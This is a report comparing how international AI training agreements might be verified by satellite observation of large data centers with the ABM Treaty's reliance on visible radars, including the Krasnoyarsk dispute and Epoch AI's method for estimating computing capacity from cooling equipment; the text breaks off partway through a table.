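# Verifying AI agreements by watching large data centers: the comparison with the ABM Treaty's radars

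## What is being compared, and what would a check on AI training have to show?

Parties to an international agreement limiting the training of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to verify that the others were complying. Developers train the most capable AI models in very large data centers, and one proposal is that governments watch these buildings from outside. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, is a natural precedent. It gave neither side a right to inspect the other's territory, so each relied on "national technical means" (its own satellites and other remote sensors). This was workable partly because a defense of a whole country would have needed large radars, which were few, visible from above and slow to build. The question is whether large AI data centers could serve the same purpose in an agreement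 on AI.

### Missile defense and the ABM Treaty

A missile defense of that period had three main components: radars to find and track incoming warheads, interceptor missiles to destroy them in flight, and launchers to fire the interceptors. The reason for limiting such defenses by treaty, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) summarizes it, was that a country facing a rival's defense has an incentive to build more offensive weapons to overwhelm it, which leads to an arms race.

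The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to deploy a defense of their national territory or provide a base for one, with narrow exceptions. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *ABM Treaty*, each party could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the two sites to one. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow. The United States chose its missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and put the system there on inactive status in 1976. The treaty also restricted radars and banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. It ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew.

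Verification rested on Article XII, which let each party use its national technical means and barred both from interfering with the other's or deliberately concealing things from them. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon counts the ABM Treaty and its companion, the SALT I interim agreement on offensive missiles, as the first arms control agreements to protect monitoring satellites. A particular worry was breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to the forbidden nationwide defense.

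### Chips, operations and megawatts

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large file of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from what the developer wants, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or do a task, without changing the parameters. A treaty has to define what counts as training. *Article II*, the list of definitions in a draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes later rounds of training on an existing model among the methods for creating frontier models (the most capable of their day), but leaves out techniques such as prompting, which do not change the parameters.

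Both kinds of work run on AI chips, processors specialized for the purpose, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Operators network thousands of them into a cluster so that they can work on one task. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. They count the size of a training run in FLOP, that is, in single operations. The two measures are related as follows:

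FLOP in a run = number of chips × peak operations per second × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, a run of that size would take just under four months. At the same fraction of peak speed, sixteen H100s in a university laboratory would need close to two thousand years, while OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI estimates at 2 × 10²¹ operations per second when complete, would need about six days. Newer runs are presumably larger, since Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold each year.

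Megawatts measure the rate at which a site draws electricity. Nvidia's standard rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. One megawatt therefore runs fewer than ten Nvidia racks. Facility power is what the whole site can draw, and IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment. Much of the difference goes to cooling. The Abilene site needs roughly 1,000 megawatts, about as much as Seattle uses on average.

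An outside observer may hope to estimate a data center's capacity, in chips or megawatts, but FLOP measures the computation an operator did with that capacity. The same cluster can spend a month on one very large training run, on many small ones, or on answering the public's questions. Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders often do not know with certainty who is using the computing inside a finished data center. Much of the difficulty in comparing data centers with radars comes from this gap between capacity and use.

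### What an agreement might forbid

The simplest rule is a ceiling on the size of training runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would ban developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold).

A duty to declare large training runs is milder. The reference case in Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) is an agreement under which the United States and China would each announce in advance any training run above a threshold and accept monitoring of it. Both could go on developing AI, and each would gain warning of the other's large runs. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible only if neither government expects a small, temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A government that was ahead and did expect this would have little reason to give warning.

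States could also limit the hardware itself. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider capping a data center's computing capacity or limiting how its operator may network the chips. Such a rule is the closest equivalent to the ABM Treaty's limits on launchers and interceptors, because it restricts equipment whether or not anyone has misused it.

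The most far-reaching proposals would halt development toward the most advanced systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have states centralize their AI chips under international verification. According to the draft, this should be fairly straightforward for large data centers, since intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

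Some rules would depend on what a model can do. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an agreed test. Satellites could not check such a rule. The other rules use computation as an imperfect stand-in for capability. Daley points out that developers can now add capabilities at the inference stage, without more training, by letting a finished model compute for longer on a problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also caution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a training run stayed under a limit on operations does not show that the limit addressed the danger.

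### Declared sites and undeclared sites

Whatever the rule, a verifier has to check that declared sites are doing what their owners declared and find any sites that nobody declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues break the problem down further. For declared work, the verifier must confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims and have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier must account for all use of known data centers, since an undeclared run can take place at a declared site, and must establish that no actor has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months.

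Checking a declared site and finding an undeclared one require different evidence. To check a declared site, a verifier needs to know what the chips are computing, and the obvious sources are inside the site: logs, inspections, or devices attached to the chips. Readings from outside may add little. For example, the power draw of a whole site is of no use if power-hungry computing unrelated to AI shares the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would remove this difficulty by banning such sharing. Observation from outside matters much more for an undeclared site, because inspectors cannot ask for access to a building until something has drawn their attention to it.

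Nuclear inspections show the danger of monitoring declared facilities well while neglecting the search for secret ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium into making them. According to Baker, its original system focused on the accounts of declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon using secret facilities in the early 1990s. Governments responded with Additional Protocols, agreements that gave the agency wider powers to investigate beyond declared facilities, and Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system.

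Declarations had some value even against a state that cheated, because a state that reports its holdings site by site has to tell a detailed lie, which a single inspection may expose. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria told the agency that it had bought a large amount of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

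Detection also has to come in time. The IAEA typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to catch a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. The equivalent measure for AI is warning time, the period between someone recognizing a violation and the violation yielding the forbidden capability. Daley observes that a regime that finds a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

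How much certainty verification must provide is partly a political question. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley argues that both governments based their numbers on how much doubt they would accept rather than on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. The parties to an AI agreement would similarly have to decide how large an undeclared training run the verifier must be able to catch, how quickly, and with what probability.

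### Earlier comparisons with nuclear arms control

Baker's 2023 survey was, as far as he could find, the first detailed study of nuclear verification for lessons about AI. He reviewed nonproliferation agreements, US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits (including the ABM Treaty), and test bans. The first US–Soviet agreements had no agreed method of verification besides national technical means, and on-site inspection came later. Baker concluded that the foreseeable difficulties for AI could become manageable by nuclear standards if states developed secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and if they started early with an incomplete verification system that they could tighten once the political will arose. His optimism is thus about on-chip mechanisms backed by inspectors, and has little bearing on what satellites could do alone.

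Later work has mostly kept that emphasis. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) presents verification of AI work in data centers as possible within a few years of serious effort, but one scheme it describes requires new verification hardware inside the buildings. Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out six layers of verification, ranging from security features in the chips to interviews with staff. One layer is national intelligence work, whose effectiveness they call unclear, and they class satellite images as a less robust supplement. Advocates of a moratorium on superintelligence, writing in *Persuasion*, are more confident. They compare the industry behind advanced AI to the traceable process of making nuclear weapons, and describe the footprints of its data centers as easy to follow by satellite. The two positions conflict only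 if satellites have to establish what goes on inside the buildings as well as find them.

Two short studies from a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026 analyzed the treaties statistically. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I, the US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The ranking is rough because the scores depend on weights that the team chose. More dangerous weapons tended to have stricter verification, though there were many exceptions, and the researchers attribute the strongest regimes to political symmetry between two rivals who could each demand the same of the other. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) found that all ten clauses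 in its dataset against interfering with national technical means, including the ABM Treaty's, belong to bilateral treaties. A multilateral treaty that protected the monitoring of AI computing in the same way would be new.

No published work appears to compare data centers with the ABM Treaty's radars in detail. Andersson Sundén and colleagues and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft both cite the treaty because it gave satellites legal protection, but neither discusses its choice of what to watch. The comparison therefore has to draw on two literatures, one on the treaty and one on monitoring AI computing.

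Arguments from across the arms control literature suggest six conditions that make a large object good to monitor, though the grouping is this report's own. The forbidden capability must be impossible without the object. Satellites must be able to see it, builders must need a long time to finish it, and its function must be recognizable from its form. There must be few such objects when the agreement begins, and the measure that separates dangerous ones from harmless ones must stay the same over the years. Data centers can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a building may be impossible to hide, but observers may still be unable to tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one.

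## Why did the ABM Treaty lean on large radars, and how well did that work?

A nationwide missile defense needs many interceptors and launchers, but how quickly either superpower could have built one depended largely on its radars. Either country could make interceptors indoors and store them out of sight, but they were nearly useless without large radars, which had to be built in the open over several years. The treaty's negotiators therefore wrote detailed rules about radars, and the most serious compliance dispute concerned a single radar in Siberia.

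### What the radars did and how long they took to build

A defender has to find an incoming warhead, predict its path, tell it apart from any decoys, and steer an interceptor to meet it. Large phased-array radars had a part in each step, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) explains. Interceptors of the period generally carried no radar transmitter and instead homed in on reflected signals from a radar on the ground.

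An ordinary radar dish projects a narrow beam and has to turn to follow its target, so it can track only one or two objects at a time. A phased-array radar has a flat, fixed face with thousands of small transmitters. A computer can point their combined beam in a new direction almost instantly by adjusting the timing of their signals. One face can cover about 60 degrees to either side and track hundreds of objects several thousand kilometers away. The building that holds it may be more than ten stories high and as long as a city block.

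Safeguard, the American system at Grand Forks, used two kinds of large radar. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar looked far beyond the border to count incoming warheads and estimate where they would land. The Missile Site Radar stood beside the defended area and guided the interceptors. It was designed with four faces to cover every direction.

The Federation of American Scientists described large phased-array radars as the "long lead-time item" of a missile defense. A country could build radars over many years, perhaps with an innocent explanation for each, and then quickly add interceptors and launchers, which need much less preparation. Counting interceptors would have given poor warning. The Los Angeles Times reported in March 1985, in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, that nobody could know how many small interceptors a country had built but not yet deployed without visiting its factories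 and storage sites.

The clearest construction dates are for Soviet radars. The table uses the dates that Podvig (2002) collected in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* for radars built mainly to warn of a missile attack.

| Radar type and site | Start | Entered service | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dnestr-M, Olenegorsk and Skrunda | Construction began 1963–64 | August 1970 | 6 to 7 years |
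| Dnepr, Sevastopol | Deployment began 1967–68 | January 1979 | About 11 years |
| Daryal, Pechora and Gabala | Government order in 1975 | 1984 and 1985 | 9 to 10 years |
| Volga, Baranovichi | Construction began 1982 | Unfinished at the end of the 1980s | More than 7 years |

A government in a hurry could presumably have built radars faster than these intervals suggest. The two Daryal radars were five years late, and some of the intervals include planning or testing as well as construction. Building the Dnestr-M radars took about five years, which is probably a better estimate of how long a determined government would have needed.

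A nationwide missile defense would have taken longer to build than any single radar. In 1988 the Pentagon's missile defense office estimated that even if the Soviet Union left the treaty at once, it could not field a nationwide system with thousands of interceptors until after 2000. This estimate deserves some weight because the office had more to gain from an alarming estimate than from a reassuring one.

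### The treaty's rules on radars

The rules aimed to ensure that each side would need several years of visible construction to build a nationwide defense. Article III, as reprinted in Russian Life (2012), limited radars at the sites where the treaty allowed a defense. Around a national capital, a party could have radars in up to six complexes, each no more than three kilometers across. At a missile field, it could have two large phased-array radars and eighteen other ABM radars.

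Early-warning radars were harder to regulate. Both governments wanted them, because they give leaders time to respond to an attack, but a radar that can track a warhead for the sake of warning can also help to intercept it. American negotiators raised this in July 1970. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records, they told the Soviet delegation that its Hen House early-warning radars had "a significant ABM potential" and that Washington would object to any increase in the anti-aircraft missiles protecting them. (Hen House was the Western name for the Dnestr and Dnepr types.)

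Article VI allowed the parties to build new early-warning radars only on the periphery of their national territory, facing outward. A radar there covers almost none of its own country's airspace, so it cannot follow warheads down to their targets or manage the interception. It is also easier for an enemy to destroy. Satellite photographs can show whether a radar is near the border and which way it faces, so the parties could check compliance without knowing anything about the radar's electronics.

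Agreed Statement F dealt with large phased-array radars built for other purposes. It set a limit on a quantity called the radar's potential:

potential = mean emitted power (in watts) × antenna area (in square meters)

The parties agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a potential above three million, with a few exceptions. They based this number on existing hardware. Under Agreed Statement B, three million was the potential of the smaller of the two large radars that the treaty allowed at a missile field. In 1978 the two governments clarified how the treaty applied to radars used only to take measurements in weapons tests, and *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) recorded the American understanding. Radars with a potential above three million were allowed only at the agreed ABM test ranges.

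Satellites can measure the size of a radar's antenna but not the power of a radar that is still under construction. This hardly mattered for the largest radars, because any useful radar of that size was bound to be far over the limit. According to Podvig, the transmitting face of a Daryal radar measures 30 by 40 meters, or 1,200 square meters. With a face that large, a radar reaches the limit at a mean power of only 2,500 watts, about what an electric kettle draws.

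The exceptions to Agreed Statement F caused trouble later. They covered radars at permitted sites and test ranges, early-warning radars on the periphery, and any radar for "tracking objects in outer space" or for verifying treaties. The negotiators did not define how a space-tracking radar differs from an early-warning radar, and a party could put a space-tracking radar anywhere.

Article XII of the treaty protected the satellites each side used for verification, and Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could raise complaints. American and Soviet delegates met there in private at least twice a year. The commission could not rule on disputes, so a dispute ended only when both governments agreed it was over.

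### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

According to Podvig, the Soviet government approved a plan for a new series of Daryal-type radars in September 1979. One of them, at Yeniseysk, north of Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, would have filled a gap in the existing network's coverage of the northeast. Construction must have begun soon afterward, because US analysts concluded in 1983 that it had been going on for several years.

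An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983, nearly four years after the plan was approved. The Los Angeles Times blamed the delay on cloud and the long Arctic night. Cloud may well have contributed, but the site is at 58 degrees north, far enough south of the Arctic Circle to have some daylight every day of the year. The newspaper put the resolution of the best satellites at about four inches, so a more likely difficulty was knowing where in Siberia to look.

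Once analysts had found the site, they could establish most of the physical facts from above. The site was about 740 kilometers from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and its antennas pointed northeast across thousands of kilometers of Soviet territory. The transmitter and receiver were in separate buildings, as at other Soviet early-warning sites. In *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, Gertz (1985) reported that the antenna bank was 22 stories high.

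The radar's legality depended on its purpose, so none of this settled the legal question. That far inland, the treaty banned radars for early warning or for managing a missile defense, but it allowed space-tracking radars of any size.

In the autumn of 1983 the American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, to halt construction until they resolved the matter. Gertz reconstructed the exchange from a classified US report. Starodubov called the charge groundless and said the radar would track objects in space, including the flights and landings of Soviet crewed spacecraft. Ellis replied that a radar in that place, facing that way, could not monitor the spacecraft's launches, entry into orbit or landings. It also closely resembled radars that the Soviets had themselves identified as early-warning radars, and it filled an obvious gap in their coverage.

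Americans agreed less about the radar's purpose than about what the photographs showed. According to Gertz, the same classified report ruled out early warning because a site on the northeastern border would have given six more minutes' notice of an attack. Experts he cites thought the radar might direct interceptors to protect missile fields in the southwest of the country. The Los Angeles Times also described it as a future "battle manager" for much of Soviet Asia.

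Independent analysts did no better at identifying the radar's purpose. John Pike and Jonathan Rich, who prepared the Federation of American Scientists study in March 1984, weighed four possible functions. They considered the site so poor for early warning that it would amount to a "late warning radar", and calculated that it could track fewer than a tenth of the satellites then in orbit. Missile defense also seemed a poor fit, because the radar's only face pointed the wrong way for several likely lines of attack and there was no sign of the other radars that a breakout would need. They concluded that it was most plausibly meant to guide weapons against satellites. They dismissed the explanation that now seems right, which is that the planners chose a site near a railway because building on permafrost in the far northeast would have been much harder and more expensive.

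On December 24, 1986, Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms control official, acknowledged in an internal note that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inward, to cover the northeastern direction of missile attack. He added that the Americans had received "numerous explanations" about the control of space and were disputing them. George Washington University has made the note available.

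Moscow had already offered, in October 1985, to stop construction if the United States gave up modernizing its early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which Moscow regarded as violations too. Washington refused to link the two. In September 1987 the Soviet government let a US congressional delegation inspect the site. The visitors found poorly constructed buildings that were still empty shells. The buildings had windows on most floors, an outside power supply, and no protection against a nuclear blast or the electrical surge that accompanies one, which are strange choices for a radar that has to direct a battle during a nuclear attack.

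The type of radar was also evidence against a missile defense role. According to Podvig, Daryal radars use wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 meters, or 150 to 200 megahertz. Radars that manage interceptions use frequencies more than ten times higher, so they can track objects more precisely and are less affected by the disturbance that nuclear explosions cause in the upper atmosphere. The CIA reportedly judged the Krasnoyarsk radar poorly designed for missile defense.

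Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced a halt to construction in October 1987. Over the next two years his government offered to remove the equipment, to turn the site into an international space center, and then to dismantle the radar completely if the United States accepted the Soviet view of what the treaty allowed in space. In September 1989 it agreed to do so without conditions. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar had violated the treaty.

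As of February 1990, demolition had not begun, though a large crane had reportedly reached the site. The US government said it would be satisfied only when enough of the radar was gone that rebuilding it would take the full construction time the treaty was supposed to guarantee. The restriction on location ended with the treaty in 2002. *Early warning*, a reference page on Russian forces, lists a newer early-warning radar operating at Yeniseysk as of 2026.

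### How much the warning was worth

The Soviet Union promised to dismantle the radar just over six years after it was detected. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times expected the radar to be operational in 1987, and Gertz gave 1988. If either date had been right and construction had continued, the radar would have been working before the two governments agreed on its purpose.

Both estimates were too early, since the September 1987 delegation found buildings without equipment. The outer structure had gone up well ahead of the electronics, and analysts who judged progress from outside probably overestimated it. The margin was therefore longer than Washington thought. Gorbachev stopped the work four years and three months after the detection, when he wanted better relations and an agreement on offensive weapons, so observation alone did not stop it.

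The photographs gave the United States a specific complaint and years to press it. Both houses of Congress voted almost unanimously to call the radar a violation. The government kept objecting but stayed in the treaty, although some officials recommended leaving. It could wait because one radar did not make a nationwide defense, and building more would have taken years and been visible too.

The United States was also prepared to counter a Soviet defense, having spent about thirty years developing penetration aids, which help missiles get past defenses. These included balloons that imitate warheads, clouds of fine wire that reflect radar signals, and warheads that maneuver on the way down. In 1987 a Pentagon official, Lawrence Woodruff, testified that a small number of missiles with decoys and wire could overcome Moscow's defense. Warning time was valuable because the United States could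 respond in less time than the Soviet Union would have needed to finish its defense.

It is hard to say how much of the treaty's success was due to its rules on radars. Neither side built a nationwide defense while the treaty was in force, but neither had a strong reason to try. Adding warheads and decoys was cheaper than building defenses to stop them, and by the late 1980s the Soviet economy could hardly have supported a new arms race. In 1989 Paul Wolfowitz, then a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that a Soviet breakout was unlikely for at least half a decade. The monitoring's record looks better because it never had to withstand a determined attempt at breakout.

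### Six conditions that made the radars useful

The large radars met the six conditions for a good object to monitor to different degrees, and none of them perfectly.

With the technology of 1972, defending a whole country against missiles required large radars. American officials worried that the Soviet Union would upgrade its anti-aircraft systems for missile defense, but the radars of those systems were too small to find fast warheads without help. The need for large radars weakened as technology changed. Under President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, infrared sensors would take over part of the radars' work. The treaty's negotiators had foreseen this kind of change, and in Agreed Statement D they agreed to discuss specific limits if either side created defenses based on "other physical principles".

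Satellites could also find and measure large radars during construction, though the late discovery at Krasnoyarsk shows that this could take time. Smaller equipment could sometimes be seen as well. In 1987 the United States noticed parts of two dismantled ABM radars near an electronics plant at Gomel, far from any permitted site, and accused the Soviet Union of deploying them. An American team inspected the parts that December, although the treaty gave it no right to, and the Soviet Union later destroyed them.

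Large radars took long enough to build that, even if one was discovered late, there was still time for a long argument and some kind of response. The exception was a smaller, modular Soviet radar that the West called Flat Twin. By some estimates, a crew could set it up on a prepared site in several months. In 1975 the Soviet Union took one apart at its test range in Kazakhstan and moved it to the Kamchatka peninsula within months. The treaty banned mobile ABM radars, and the two delegations had a common understanding that this ruled out any that were "not permanent fixed types", but a radar that takes months to relocate falls somewhere between fixed and mobile. A nationwide system of Flat Twins would still have taken years to build, and the Soviet Union later abandoned the program.

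The main weakness of relying on radars was that their function was hard to recognize. Early warning, space tracking and missile defense need similar equipment, and operators often use one radar for more than one of these purposes. The first Soviet early-warning radars were adapted from radars for space surveillance and anti-satellite weapons, as Podvig notes, and Russia still uses its early-warning network to track satellites. Comparing the Krasnoyarsk radar with known radars narrowed down its possible functions, but could not rule out a new use for a familiar design.

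The rule that early-warning radars face outward did not always give a clear answer either. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that two American early-warning radars then under construction, in Georgia and Texas, would each cover 240 degrees, including significant parts of the United States. Arms control analysts later suggested that space-tracking radars should be physically able to look only upward, which would have let an observer recognize their purpose from their shape.

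There were also few large radars when the treaty began. In 1972 the Soviet early-warning network had two sites, at Olenegorsk and Skrunda, and the defense of Moscow had its own radars. Each government could know every one of the other's existing radars and exempt them from the new rules without much risk. But the treaty did not limit how many early-warning radars each side could add on its periphery. By 1990 the United States counted eight new Soviet radars of the Krasnoyarsk type in legal positions, and the Bush administration warned that together they might provide the part of a nationwide defense that takes longest to build. Proposals for clarifying the treaty included a ceiling on large phased-array radars or on the number of their antenna faces. A defense that relied on so few radars would also be fragile, because an attacker could blind it by destroying a handful of buildings.

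Finally, the limit of three million watt-square-meters was a fixed quantity, so neither side had to renegotiate it whenever the other built something new. But it covered only power and area, and a radar's performance also depends on the computers that process its signals. The Federation's analysts considered the computers more important than the size of the transmitter. They observed that Soviet designers used very large transmitters to make up for weak computing, while American radars had become smaller and more capable. A radar just under the limit could therefore do more in 1984 than one of the same potential could have done in 1972.

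## What can be measured at a large AI data center from outside?

A photograph could show the size of a Soviet radar's antenna, but not how powerful its transmitter would be or how good its computers were. Similarly, an observer looking at a data center from above sees mainly its power and cooling equipment, because the chips are indoors. Analysts can use that equipment to estimate how much computing a site could support, but they must first know where the site is, and each step of the estimate adds error.

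### Buildings, electricity and cooling

Most public work relies on electro-optical images, which are satellite photographs in visible and near-infrared light. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) explains how to read them. The Federation says the author, Christina Krawec, previously worked at the IAEA and the US Department of Defense. She also helped annotate images for Epoch AI, whose estimates she uses, so the two sources are not fully independent.

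Most of the features that matter are recognizable when each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimeters or smaller. A recent image of that quality can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-meter pixels, which show cleared land and new buildings.

The data hall, which holds the chips, is usually the largest building on the site and has a flat, pale roof. It can look like a warehouse, but it has electrical and cooling equipment around its edges instead of trucks and loading areas. A data center's size is a poor guide to the amount of computing inside. By Epoch AI's measurements, the Stargate site at Abilene covers 3.5 square kilometers, nine times the area of Colossus 1, the first data center that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, Tennessee.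 But Abilene's estimated IT power in November 2026 was less than two and a half times that of Colossus 1.

Electrical equipment is more informative. A substation, where power arrives from the grid, typically looks like a gray concrete lot with transformers and steel frames, although in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building. The exhaust stacks of gas turbines look like circles from above. Backup generators are long, narrow boxes in neat rows beside the hall. They used to be a good guide to a site's peak demand, but operators of the largest AI data centers increasingly install less backup power than the site can draw.

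At Colossus 1, the local utility published a satellite image labeling one substation as supplying 8 megawatts and a planned one as supplying 150. The Federation of American Scientists study inferred from the size of a third substation that it would also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the amount xAI had asked the utility to add. The inference worked because the utility had already labeled a similar substation nearby, and an observer without that label would have had less evidence.

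Cooling equipment is usually the best clue. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site that draws hundreds of megawatts must get rid of nearly as much heat. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans on top. Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, have a few much larger fans, often several meters across. Some sites instead use air-cooled condensers, which stand outside in large arrays and can be mistaken for cooling towers.

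Some sites have less obvious equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Amazon's standard data center buildings have no conspicuous fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building, but it would presumably appeal to a builder who wanted to conceal a site's capacity.

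### Signs that a site is running

Observers can tell from finished equipment what a site could do, but not whether it is doing it. Krawec considers electro-optical images better for tracking construction than operation, because staff cars may be the only visible activity once a building is complete.

*Huawei Horinger* reports that Epoch AI's analysts judged buildings at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to be running, partly because satellite images showed colored traces on the cooling fans. A satellite camera can record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. The analysts also looked for water vapor above the cooling towers. Neither sign shows how heavily the operator is using the chips.

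Thermal images could in principle show more, because equipment under load gives off more heat. The boldest claims come from SatVu, a London company that sells such images. In December 2025 it published a thermal image of a data center at Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter resolution, and said that the image distinguished active cooling units and transformers from idle ones (SatVu 2025). SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that changes in heat often reveal a site's start-up days or weeks before its owner announces it.

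These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the Rockdale site mines bitcoin. SatVu described the picture as showing activity in near real time, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that the camera on the satellite that took it had since failed, and that SatVu had nothing in orbit when it released the image. SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026. It also advertises monitoring in any weather, but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared light. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, heat from roofs, cooling equipment and substations should be visible at that resolution, but the study leaves the question to future research.

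Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is operating. A government relying on national technical means could not do this, because it would have to fly the drones over the other country's territory.

### From fans to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has published the most detailed method for estimating computing capacity from pictures of cooling equipment. Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team focuses on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power.

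The first step is to identify the type of cooling and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products with features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. It then estimates the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

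The overhead is necessary because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The next formula gives the demand of the whole site:

facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

Power usage effectiveness is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for other operators. The ratio for its whole data set is about 1.3.

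To estimate the number of chips, analysts have to know or guess their type:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead accounts for other parts of the server, such as memory and ordinary processors. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. When nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was probably buying one quarter before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building that began operating by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s.

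Finally, the analysts convert the chips into a common unit:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the speed of one H100 using 8-bit numbers, which is about twice its speed using 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use the 8-bit format.

Most of the uncertainty in the power estimate comes from the first step. A satellite image can show a fan but not its speed, and product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to double the estimate. In practice the errors have been smaller. When Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, its cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. The method may be somewhat less accurate than these results suggest, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using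 the same reference data. Overall, Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

One of the best checks on estimates of cooling capacity comes from a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Analysts counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit document, implied almost exactly the same capacity. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at only 79 megawatts. An operator may install spare cooling for hot days or breakdowns, so even a perfect measurement of cooling capacity can overstate the computing inside.

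### Colossus 2, step by step

xAI's second Memphis data center is a useful example because a company filing later gave the number of chips and their power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records 121 air-cooled chillers in a satellite image from September 8, 2025, enough to support about 200 megawatts, or 1.65 megawatts each. By October 19 the site's first cluster appeared to be running. The filing, which SpaceX made before selling shares to the public, put that cluster at roughly 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone, so multiplying by 1.14 gives 239 megawatts of IT power.

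The table compares the results an observer would get from the chillers and from the filing. The chiller column treats the 200 megawatts as IT power and assumes the observer has identified the chips correctly.

| Quantity | From the chillers | From the filing | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 200 MW | 239 MW | Fan speed and unit design; a factor of 1.4 in most cases, 2 at worst |
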